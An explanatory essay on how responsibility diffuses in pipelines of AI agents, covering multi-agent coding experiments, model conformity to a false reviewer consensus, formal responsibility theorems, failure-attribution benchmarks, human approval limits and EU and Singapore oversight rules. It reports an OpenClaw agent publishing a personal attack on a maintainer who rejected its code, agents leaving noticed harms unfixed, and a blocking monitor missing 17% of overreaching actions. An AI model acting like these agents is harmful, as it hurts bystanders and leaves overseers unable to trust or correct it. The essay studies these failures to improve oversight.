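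### One owner worked better than eight

The researchers also changed how the sepsis teams worked. Because they chose the arrangement for each run, these results are better evidence of cause. Most changes did little. They tried having coders review one another's modules, giving each coder a separate reviewer, and having the manager review everything, but none of these closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close it either.

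Making one of the eight coders the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average, though less consistently with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Adding a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, raised the gain to 32 points, and teams then caught about the same share as single agents. The document alone added about 15 points but didn't make agents test more, so it probably just made each coder more cautious. In the recommender task, the lead and document together also nearly closed the gap between teams and single agents for every model except Opus 4.6.

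The arrangement with eight owners resembles the *Lexos* case, where five lawyers all had a duty to check a brief and none looked up the citations. The agents faced no fine, so deterrence can't explain the difference between having one owner and having eight. A safety lead has a definite job, while eight coders who are all responsible for the whole system still have to work out which of them will test it.

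Most of the agents' behaviour in the experiment looks like a gap in the division of labour, because nobody was assigned to test the whole program. The coders had narrow tasks, and developers usually want agents to stay within their tasks, since an agent that rewrites other people's files can do damage too. The agents that noticed harm and left it alone behaved more like human bystanders, but they too may simply have been following their instructions. The researchers did not measure how hard each coder worked on its own module, so the experiment does not show that the agents made less effort.

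A smaller test used business consulting requests, ranging from managing a factory's waste to evading sanctions. Sonnet 4.6 scored how ethical the proposals were, using principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored lower than a single agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher than the single agent. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models.

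All of these results come from one company's models, with the single agent's choice taken as the right one. The goals conflicted, so a team that missed more patients also spent less money. Few people would defend that trade when a missed case is fatal, but in an ordinary business task it may be less clear that the team chose wrongly.

### Models that give way to an announced consensus

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for social loafing. Each model had to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered through a computer log. The prompt began with a wrong identifier, presented as an unverified guess. It also contained background text from one of three public benchmarks: software bug reports, questions for a general assistant, or long conversations. There were 100 texts from each benchmark and 25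 versions of the prompt, for a total of 22,500 runs across the three models.

In some versions, the prompt mentioned no reviewers. In others, it said that one named AI model would evaluate the answer. In the rest, it said that two, three or five models would evaluate the answer and had already agreed unanimously on the wrong identifier. No reviewer existed, so the tested models were responding only to a description.

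| Model and background text | No reviewer | One reviewer, no stated view | Two who agree on the wrong answer | Five who agree on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, bug reports | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, assistant questions | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, conversations | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, bug reports | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, assistant questions | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
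| Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversations | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of correct answers barely changed with what the prompt said about reviewers. It was 100% on two of the backgrounds and between 50% and 52% on the conversations.

Despite the paper's title, this pattern doesn't fit the bystander effect well. Mentioning a reviewer who expressed no view usually made little difference. Accuracy fell when the reviewers endorsed a wrong answer, which looks like conformity to a majority. Accuracy then rose in five of the six rows when the number of reviewers went from two to five. If responsibility were being diffused, it should have fallen further.

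The design also can't confirm Shehata and Li's suggestion that two reviewers are the danger point, because the second reviewer and the false consensus always appeared together. A test would need one condition with a single reviewer who endorses the wrong answer and another with two reviewers who say nothing.

Shehata and Li express their theory as *S* = *S*₀ × e^(−*HL*/*γ*), where *S* is the chance that a model keeps to its own reasoning, *S*₀ is that chance without reviewers, *H* is the task's difficulty, *L* is the social pressure and *γ* is the model's resistance. They assumed the exponential form. They also let the pressure depend on who the reviewers are and their order in the prompt, so the rise in accuracy from two reviewers to five does not refute the formula. In one comparison, swapping the order of two reviewers raised accuracy from 37% to 61%.

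The models' written reasoning gives little evidence that they tried less hard. On bug reports with two reviewers, GPT-5.4 scored 3.4 out of 5 for citing the relevant facts but gave the right answer only 23% of the time. In many runs, it had apparently done much of the work and then given the reviewers' answer. On assistant questions, it wrote down almost no reasoning even when it answered every question correctly, so the lack of written reasoning there doesn't show that it skipped the work.

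The result still suggests that, in the four-agent law firm, a note saying two other agents have approved a draft could lead the next agent to accept an error it would otherwise have rejected. To reduce this risk, the checking agent could work from the draft and the original judgments, and see the other agents' opinions only after recording its own.

### When several agents could each have prevented a harm

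Some researchers study the diffusion of responsibility mathematically, by asking who had the power to prevent an outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in which two factories pollute a river and kill its fish, which would have survived if only one had polluted. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, whatever the other did.

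In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) call an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have guaranteed a different outcome no matter what the others did. This follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's formulation of the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. A decision procedure allows diffusion if it can end in an outcome for which at least two agents are responsible. The factories' procedure allows diffusion because both factories are responsible for the dead fish.

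On this definition, sharing responsibility does not make either factory less responsible. The objection to diffusion here is that each factory can blame the other.

The theorem covers decisions in which agents act in turn and can see every earlier move. Suppose factory A chooses first. If both factories pollute, factory B is responsible because it had the last chance to save the fish. Factory A is responsible too, because staying clean would have saved the fish whatever B chose. There is no diffusion of responsibility if A alone decides what both factories do.

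Naumov and Tao prove that two parties can avoid diffusion only if one of them decides alone. Letting A choose whether to decide or to pass the decision to B doesn't help. A could have kept the decision and picked any outcome, so both A and B would be responsible for whatever B did. More generally, the two can be treated as players competing to become the one who decides. In any finite two-player game with a winner and a loser, where the players take turns and hide nothing, one player can force a win. That player could have become the one who decides and picked any outcome, and is therefore responsible for all of them. To avoid diffusion, the other party must never have a choice that affects the outcome.

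A third party makes another arrangement possible. Suppose a coordinator picks one of two reviewers, who then decides alone whether to file a document. The coordinator can't guarantee either result, and the other reviewer has no say, so only the chosen reviewer is responsible. Naumov and Tao call this an "elected dictatorship". They prove that every procedure of this kind without diffusion of responsibility, however many agents it has, must at some point let one agent choose any of the possible outcomes.

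A dictator in this sense does not by itself prevent responsibility from diffusing. The US Congress can kill a bill by rejecting it, or pass one by overriding the president's veto, so it can obtain either outcome. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override, either could have made it law, and both are responsible for its failure.

### When no agent could have prevented it

Jiang and Naumov also study the opposite problem, a responsibility gap, in which a harm occurs and no agent is responsible for it. In their model, each agent acts once in a fixed order and knows what the earlier agents did. If *γ* stands for an acceptable outcome and *v*ᵢ for the action of agent *i*, that agent is responsible for a harm if, given the earlier actions,

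∃*v*ᵢ ∀*v*ᵢ₊₁ … ∀*v*ₙ *γ*.

In words, some action by the agent would have ensured an acceptable outcome whatever the later agents did.

In many American states, for example, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a board and the governor agree to clemency. If both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible under this definition, because neither alone could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival. This gap in responsibility remains even if the board decides first.

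Agent pipelines can have both responsibility gaps and diffusion of responsibility. Suppose a brief comes out right only if the research agent and the drafting agent both do their jobs, and neither can correct the other. If both make errors, there is a gap, because neither agent could have ensured a correct brief by doing its own job well. If the checking agent and the filing agent can each stop a bad brief and both let it through, there is diffusion. Giving one more agent the power to stop errors can therefore close a gap and create diffusion at the same time.

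Changing the order in which agents decide sometimes ensures that someone is responsible for a failure. In another example, a dance team of one woman and two men must send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony. If all three choose their costumes independently and neither man matches the woman, nobody is responsible. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a mismatch. If she chooses first, either man could match her, so both men are responsible if neither does.

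Jiang and Naumov prove that when a compact formula describes a procedure, checking whether it is free of gaps or free of diffusion is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems. This means no general method can do either check quickly for large procedures unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A chain of four agents with two choices each is still easy to check, because a program can go through all 16 combinations.

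### What the theorem leaves out

The model does not account for competence. If two independent reviewers each miss one error in five, and either can stop a document, only 4% of errors get through. Letting one of them decide alone removes the diffusion of responsibility but lets through 20%. A firm that redesigned its checks to satisfy the theorem could therefore make blame clearer but let through five times as many errors.

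The model also does not account for whether agents could tell that a citation was false, though they can see one another's moves. An agent with the power to reject a draft counts as responsible even if it had no access to the cited judgment. The model also leaves out degrees of fault, assigned duties and the effort of checking.

The theorem does not cover secret votes. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion of responsibility without making any voter a dictator. But with three or more voters, no single voter can guarantee the result, so there may be nobody responsible for a bad decision.

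Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the theorem does not predict their results, because they measured whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. Their most useful change was also milder than a dictatorship, since it put a safety lead in charge of one check while the other seven coders kept writing code. Naming who will do a check seems to give much of the benefit without stopping others from catching mistakes.

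### Finding the faulty step

When a pipeline fails, developers want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step, a problem researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark for it, Who&When, which contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. Experts labelled the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

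Methods for tracing errors are scored by the share of logs in which they identify the right agent (agent-level accuracy) or the exact step (step-level accuracy). Finding the step is harder because one agent may act many times. In 2025 the best results were 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps.

Scores have since risen considerably. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply gave the logs to newer models and asked for the faulty step. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a more elaborate method around the older GPT-4o. The method works backwards from the failure and separates steps that introduce an error from steps that only pass it on. It then checks, for up to four candidate steps, whether the run would have succeeded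 if that step had been corrected.

| Method | Shorter logs: agent | Shorter logs: step | Longer logs: agent | Longer logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
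| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

A plain request to a 2026 model therefore works about as well as a purpose-built method on an older one. The comparison is rough. The longer-log scores from Zheng and colleagues are all multiples of 1/28, so one log can change a result by 3.6 percentage points. On those longer logs, which are closer to real work, every method picks the wrong step more than 60% of the time.

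Looking closely at handoffs helps somewhat with tracing errors. Guo and colleagues' method estimates which earlier steps each agent relied on, then classifies whether the agent used them faithfully, introduced a new error, repeated an old one, or repaired one. Knowing only who relied on whom gave mixed results. Adding the classifications raised step-level accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets of logs where they tested this. On three sets, examining 13% to 23% of the handoffs was enough.

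### What limits the scores

Many logs leave out the information developers most need to trace an error. Who&When, for example, records what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the cases in Who&When can't be reliably settled from such logs. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records and found that full logs raised accuracy in identifying the responsible agent from about 54% to 66%, and in identifying the step where the error occurred from about 17% to 30%. Rerunning the system to test the method's guesses raised accuracy on the step to 33%. A firm that saves only its agents' finished messages will therefore find errors harder to trace.

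Some high scores on other benchmarks come from clues that have little to do with the mistake. Researchers often create failures by inserting an error into a run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined one system in the benchmark Who&When Pro and found that the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Choosing the last step with any recorded reasoning therefore identified the error 99.7% of the time.

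Small models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. But they had learned to identify where the reasoning stopped, so they lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error, while GPT-4.1 lost about 4.

Natural failures are a better guide to real use. On another benchmark, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a simple program that looked only at the words of one turn at a time each found 50.3% of the errors. On natural failures alone, GPT-4.1 found 54.5% and the simple program found 20.0%. The original Who&When uses natural failures, so the results in the table are less exposed to this problem.

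The labels are uncertain. The three experts who labeled Who&When spent about 84 hours on it, nearly half an hour per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers before they discussed them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when three people marked the steps they thought had caused a failure, all three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one person. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes inconsistent labels in another benchmark, TRAIL, where the marked passage is not always where the error began. A method that identifies a real cause in such logs could still lose points.

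Models may also be able to locate more errors than they report. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. For one, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the faulty step in 47.6% of the shorter logs, while the model itself found it in at most 14.3% when asked directly. But the classifier learned from the benchmark's labels, so it may have learned patterns in the labelling as well as signs of the error.

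### Why the faulty step does not settle who is responsible

Even a perfect method for tracing errors would not settle who is responsible, because its answer depends on a rule for choosing among several contributing errors. In the law firm's pipeline, the research agent misreported a judgment and the checking agent let the error through. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the research agent's error was decisive because it came first and correcting it would have saved the brief.

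Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent if its job included catching such mistakes, because the brief could still have been fixed until the agent missed this one. If the firm had told it only to compare the draft with the notes, they would place the blame elsewhere, even though the log would be the same.

The answer is different under Naumov and Tao's definition. The drafting agent is responsible if it could have left the statement out, the checking agent if it could have rejected the draft, and the filing agent if it could have refused to submit it. The research agent is not responsible if the drafting agent could have introduced a false statement anyway.

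Each rule suits a different purpose. The earliest error shows a developer which component to repair. A missed check shows where the safeguards failed. The power to prevent the outcome shows which agents could have intervened, but not whether they had any way of knowing they should.

None of these answers settles who should explain the error to a judge or pay for it. An agent can't be fined or lose a licence, and Jiang and Naumov suggest that legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. The person most at fault may not appear in the log. Before the pipeline ran, someone told the checking agent to compare the draft with the notes but gave it no access to the judgments, which made this error almost impossible to catch.

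## What a human who approves agents' work can be held responsible for

Companies often have a person approve what an agent pipeline produces before it goes out. At the law firm with four agents, a lawyer might click "approve" before the filing agent submits the brief. Under Rule 11, that lawyer is responsible for every citation in it. What the lawyer could realistically have checked determines whether this approval prevents any errors and whether it is fair to blame the lawyer for those that remain.

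### What an approver needs

An approver needs to know what the agents did, including which documents they read and which actions they have already taken. The approver also needs the skill to recognise a mistake, enough time to look for one, and the power to stop the work without being penalised for the delay.

An approver can lack any one of these. A lawyer who sees only the finished brief has no sign that the research agent misread a judgment. The associate in *Lexos* could have looked up the false citations, but his superiors had asked him only for light edits. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, an approver who could reject any of 200 items would still be responsible for every bad one.

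An approver can have everything needed for a good check and still miss errors. The doctors in Biro's experiment were qualified and free to rewrite the AI-drafted messages, yet they missed two thirds of the faulty ones. An approver who has what the check requires and still lets an error through is to blame for that error. One who lacks time or information is at fault for something narrower, such as approving the work without saying that nobody had checked it.

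Courts don't always distinguish between people who had no time to check the work and people who had time but didn't. A lawyer who has no time to check a brief can refuse to sign it, so judges treat a shortage of time as a weak excuse. An employee whose whole job is to approve agents' work can't refuse as easily.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control. The operator then protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

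One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they responded wrongly. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots. But Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems, so they had little practice flying by hand. Under the certification standards, the autopilot worked correctly as long as it gave the pilots the specified time to take over.

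At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. They misread the situation partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. Newspapers blamed human error, although a clogged pipe that contributed to the accident had caused trouble for weeks and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

Elish also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Someone who approves agents' work is more like the pilots, because they can usually find the error if they have time to look.

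Elish studied a few famous accidents, and looked at public blame rather than court judgments. The operators also made real mistakes, which is why the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a hard case. Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian, and its self-driving mode disabled the car's own automatic braking. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Investigators concluded that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some of the blame, but Uber had assigned her to watch a car that mostly drove itself, which people do badly for long periods.

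### Two hours for 200 items

Suppose agents produce 200 items a day, each item takes five minutes to check properly, and one employee has two hours a day to approve them. Checking everything would take 16 hours and 40 minutes. In two hours, the approver can check 24 items properly or spend an average of 36 seconds on all 200.

If 2% of the items are wrong, about four errors arrive each day. The chance that a random sample of 24 contains none of them is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%, so the approver sees an error on only about 38% of days. On average, the sample contains about half an error a day, and the other three and a half are approved and sent out.

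Random sampling is still a good way to monitor the agents. Over a five-day week, the approver checks 120 items and has a 91% chance of seeing at least one error. Seeing one can alert the firm to a problem with the pipeline, but it doesn't correct any errors in the 880 unchecked items.

The approver can find more errors by choosing which items to check. Suppose 20 of the 200 items involve payments or unusual requests, and half of the errors are among them. Checking all 20, plus four of the others at random, would find about two errors a day. The gain depends on the firm being right about where the errors are. Checking the four random items tests that guess, but slowly, because they would include an error only about once a month. The firm should also consider how much harm an error does and whether anyone can undo it. An email to a client, for example, has to be corrected before it is sent,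 unlike an internal note.

Software can screen all 200 items and pass on only the suspicious ones. A program that flags 90% of the wrong items and 5% of the correct ones would produce about 13 flags a day, which take 67 minutes to check. If it flagged 15% of the correct items, there would be 33 flags and the approver would run out of time:

| What the approver checks | Items checked | Errors found a day, out of about four |
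|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 24 | 0.5 |
| All 20 high-risk items and four others | 24 | 2.0 |
| Everything the program flags, with 5% false alarms | 13 | 3.6 |
| As many flags as time allows, with 15% false alarms | 24 of 33 | 2.6 |

These figures hold only if the approver recognises every error on reading it, so real results would be worse. The 90% is also too high for errors that take judgment to spot, such as a real case that the draft misdescribes.

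Radiologists have more experience than most professionals with software of this kind. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency examinations that two radiologists and three AI programs checked for bleeding inside the skull. Of the 176 confirmed bleeds, the programs flagged 24 that the first radiologist had missed. The second radiologist found 16 of those but missed the other eight. The researchers re-examined only the examinations that at least one radiologist or program had marked as positive, so the count would not include a bleed that all five missed.

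In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 22 of 65 radiologists said the extra time they spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits. Only two said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their own first impression.

In one arrangement, a case gets another look when its two readers disagree. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, software and a person each read photographs of the back of the eye, and an arbitrator settled their differences. This greatly reduced the reading work compared with using two human readers, and accuracy was comparable in some settings. However, the software replaced only one of the two readers, and the employee with two hours doesn't have time to do the other's reading.

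### How developers approve agents' actions

Coding agents usually ask permission before they edit files or run commands. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who nearly always says yes has little reason to read the next request closely.

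Another Anthropic study from 2026 found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That makes sense for code changes, which a developer can reverse, but not for an action that is over before anyone notices it. Neither study measured how many harmful actions users caught.

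Anthropic has since let a second model decide which actions to block. In the company's own test on 52 real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions, this model failed to block 17%. The developer using the agent usually remains responsible for those actions because, as Treude points out, vendors' terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own use of the tool.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who used AI

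Few malpractice cases about AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two cases in which a radiologist had missed something serious, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

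When the description of that case mentioned no AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. Nearly three quarters did when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, but that fell to a third when the researchers also told participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

A second study tested whether the order of work affects blame. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the warning. In the other, the radiologist looked at the scan both before and after the warning. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) faulted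 the radiologist who looked once, and 74 of 140 (53%) faulted the one who looked twice.

The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient had the same outcome in both versions, so participants were apparently judging how the radiologist reached the decision. The study can't show whether they gave credit for the second look or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's, because it didn't test the two separately. It also doesn't show that looking twice catches more bleeds. A hospital could therefore require a second look that protects its doctors in court but does little for patients.

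Real jurors hear experts and deliberate, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. But they suggest that an approver who overrules a correct warning will look worse than one who never had a warning, which gives approvers a reason to act on every warning. The scan readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* said that the legal risk made it hard not to follow up on what the AI had flagged. Some follow-up tests are invasive and put patients at risk.

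An approver of AI-drafted work more often faces the opposite problem, where the AI makes the error and no warning appears. The closest condition in these studies is when both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed. Half of the participants still blamed the radiologist, so it is not much of a defence that the AI made the same mistake.

### A record for each handoff

Approvers could do more with their time if they knew what had already happened to each item. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (Kadir, Liow and colleagues, 2026) covers a system in which teachers describe an app in ordinary language, and a series of models and fixed rules then plan, write and check it. The researchers traced six attempts from three accounts at a workshop in Singapore.

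A teacher asked for an app that would discuss originality and critical thinking with students. The system classed this as "retrieval practice" and produced a flashcard exercise. An automatic check of the software package and its security then gave the app 95, where the pass mark was 60. The check had not tested whether the app was what the teacher wanted, but an approver who saw only the 95 might have assumed that it was. Another stage had recommended a manual review.

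The logs were also misleading because they listed answers the system had produced itself as "clarification answered" events, which sound like replies from the teacher. A firm that relied on such a log after an accident might blame someone for a decision that nobody had asked them to make.

Kadir and colleagues propose a record with six fields for each handoff. The right-hand column below applies it to the moment when the law firm's checking agent passes the draft to the filing agent:

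| Field | What it records | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source commitment | What the person originally asked for | Cite only judgments that support the client |
| Transformation | What changed along the way | A judgment became a one-line note, then an argument |
| Responsible party | The model, template, rule or reviewer behind the change | Research agent wrote the note; drafting agent wrote the argument |
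| Evidence and its scope | What the check covered and what it left out | The draft matches the notes; nobody compared the notes with the judgment |
| Repair path | How somebody can challenge or correct the change | The lawyer can return the citation to the research agent |
| Consequence | What may happen next as a result | No filing until somebody reads the judgment |

The fourth field would help an approver most, because it shows where to spend the five minutes. The second is less reliable, because an agent that misreads a judgment would not detect that it had changed the meaning, and its entry would look normal. Kadir and colleagues call the record a design proposition and have not built or tested it. Volume would also be a problem. With three handoffs per item, 200 items a day would produce 600 records, so software would have to pick out the ones with gaps in their evidence.

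Agents that send emails or move money need records of more than documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes an entry for each handoff and for each of eight stages, from the source data to the feedback that follows an action. The entry for an action would include the tool and permission the agent used, the value involved and whether the action can be reversed. The entry for its effect would include the other party and whether the action has been reversed. With these fields, a firm could sort the day's items by possible harm before the approver starts.

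### Google DeepMind's rules for delegation between agents

Agents may also delegate work to other agents, including ones that belong to other companies. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes how responsibility should work in such chains.

Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C. B must check C's part and sign a statement that it did. A then checks B's own work and the signed statement. If C's mistake causes a loss, A claims against B under their agreement, and B claims against C under theirs. Like a lawyer who signs a brief drafted by a contract writer, B can't avoid liability by blaming its subcontractor.

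Long chains would also have "liability firebreaks", points where an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. Since an agent has no money of its own, the first option works only if a company or insurer covers its liability.

Other parts of the proposal concern the human's limited attention. Agents should delegate only tasks whose results somebody can verify, and split the others until the pieces are verifiable. Each agent should pass on only the permissions the smaller task needs. Routine, low-risk steps should go ahead without interruption, while uncertain or unexpected ones should require the human to act or give reasons. Tomašev and colleagues want to avoid asking for approval so often that people stop reading the requests, and they warn against adding people to a chain merely to absorb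 liability. They also suggest giving humans some tasks that agents could do, so they keep the skills to judge the results.

No experiment has tested this design. A signed statement proves that B claimed to have checked C's work, not that B checked it well, and a false assurance may make A less careful. Splitting a task into verifiable pieces can also leave the whole poorly tested. In the experiment with teams of Claude models, each coder had a module, and too few of them tested the finished program. Firebreaks that send questions back to the human also use up the two hours.

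*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) makes a simpler proposal for offices, that every AI output should have a named human owner. This would settle in advance who is responsible for each output, a question the two firms in *Lacey* never asked. But an owner without time to check the output becomes a crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little chance to catch. Bara notes that a person may need hours to check a 20-page report that an AI wrote in seconds, and wants teams to set aside time for checking when they plan the work. The proposal has not been tested in the field. Bara expects resistance, because checking is hardest to justify when the AI seems to be working well.

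### Oversight rules in the European Union and Singapore

The EU's AI Act turns some of the conditions for meaningful approval into legal duties. They apply to "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and helping judges to research and interpret the law. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

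The Act therefore covers knowledge, competence and power. It sets no minimum time for a decision, so a regulator who objected to 36 seconds per item would probably have to argue that the approver lacked the necessary support. The duties fall on organisations, not the individual overseer. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

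These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An ordinary law firm's brief or a consultant's report is not on the high-risk list, so most of the documents discussed so far would fall outside these duties anyway.

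Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and give users the information and training they need. It recommends that humans approve agents' work at chosen checkpoints, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and that organisations regularly audit whether that approval still works, since an approver might be accepting everything. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

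### Can a system make accountability impossible?

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements of people, software and institutions leave nobody who can be accountable, however hard anyone tries. An AI agent can't accept judgment or face consequences. The people around it may also be unable to answer for it if no one can trace the decision, each company uses its terms to pass the blame to the next, and the person nominally in charge has no power to intervene.

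They drew up 20 conditions of this kind from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own accounts. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent submitted a code change to a popular programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him under a human-looking identity. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent.

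A company that deploys an agent in a process nobody can review may be responsible for that choice, even if nobody could have stopped a particular error. Philosophers call this tracing. A drunk driver who can't control the car, for example, is still responsible for the crash because the driver chose to drink before driving. California's AB 316 supports this approach by barring the defense that the AI acted autonomously.

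Nguyen and colleagues' position is compatible with this reply, because they claim that accountability is impossible while an arrangement lasts but accept that changing the arrangement may make it possible. Some of their 20 conditions are also weaker than the paper's title suggests. For example, nobody can sue or imprison software, but courts readily hold a lorry's owner liable even though the lorry can't be sued or imprisoned either. Finding 17 conditions therefore shows only that accountability is at risk.

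Tracing requires a deployer who can be found, which the maintainer did not have for a week, and a kind of harm that the deployer could have foreseen. It also provides only part of what accountability normally includes, since a victim might receive compensation without an explanation. The person who ran the OpenClaw agent, for example, could explain why they let it publish without approval, but perhaps not why it attacked the maintainer.

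Tracing gives a reasonable division of responsibility for the 200 items. The employee is responsible for the 24 items they checked and for being honest that they did not check the other 176. If they mark all 200 as "reviewed", they are making a false statement, no matter who set their hours. The manager who knew the volume and allowed two hours for it is responsible for letting the unchecked items go out. The manager's responsibility is clearer still if the employee had warned that the time was too short.
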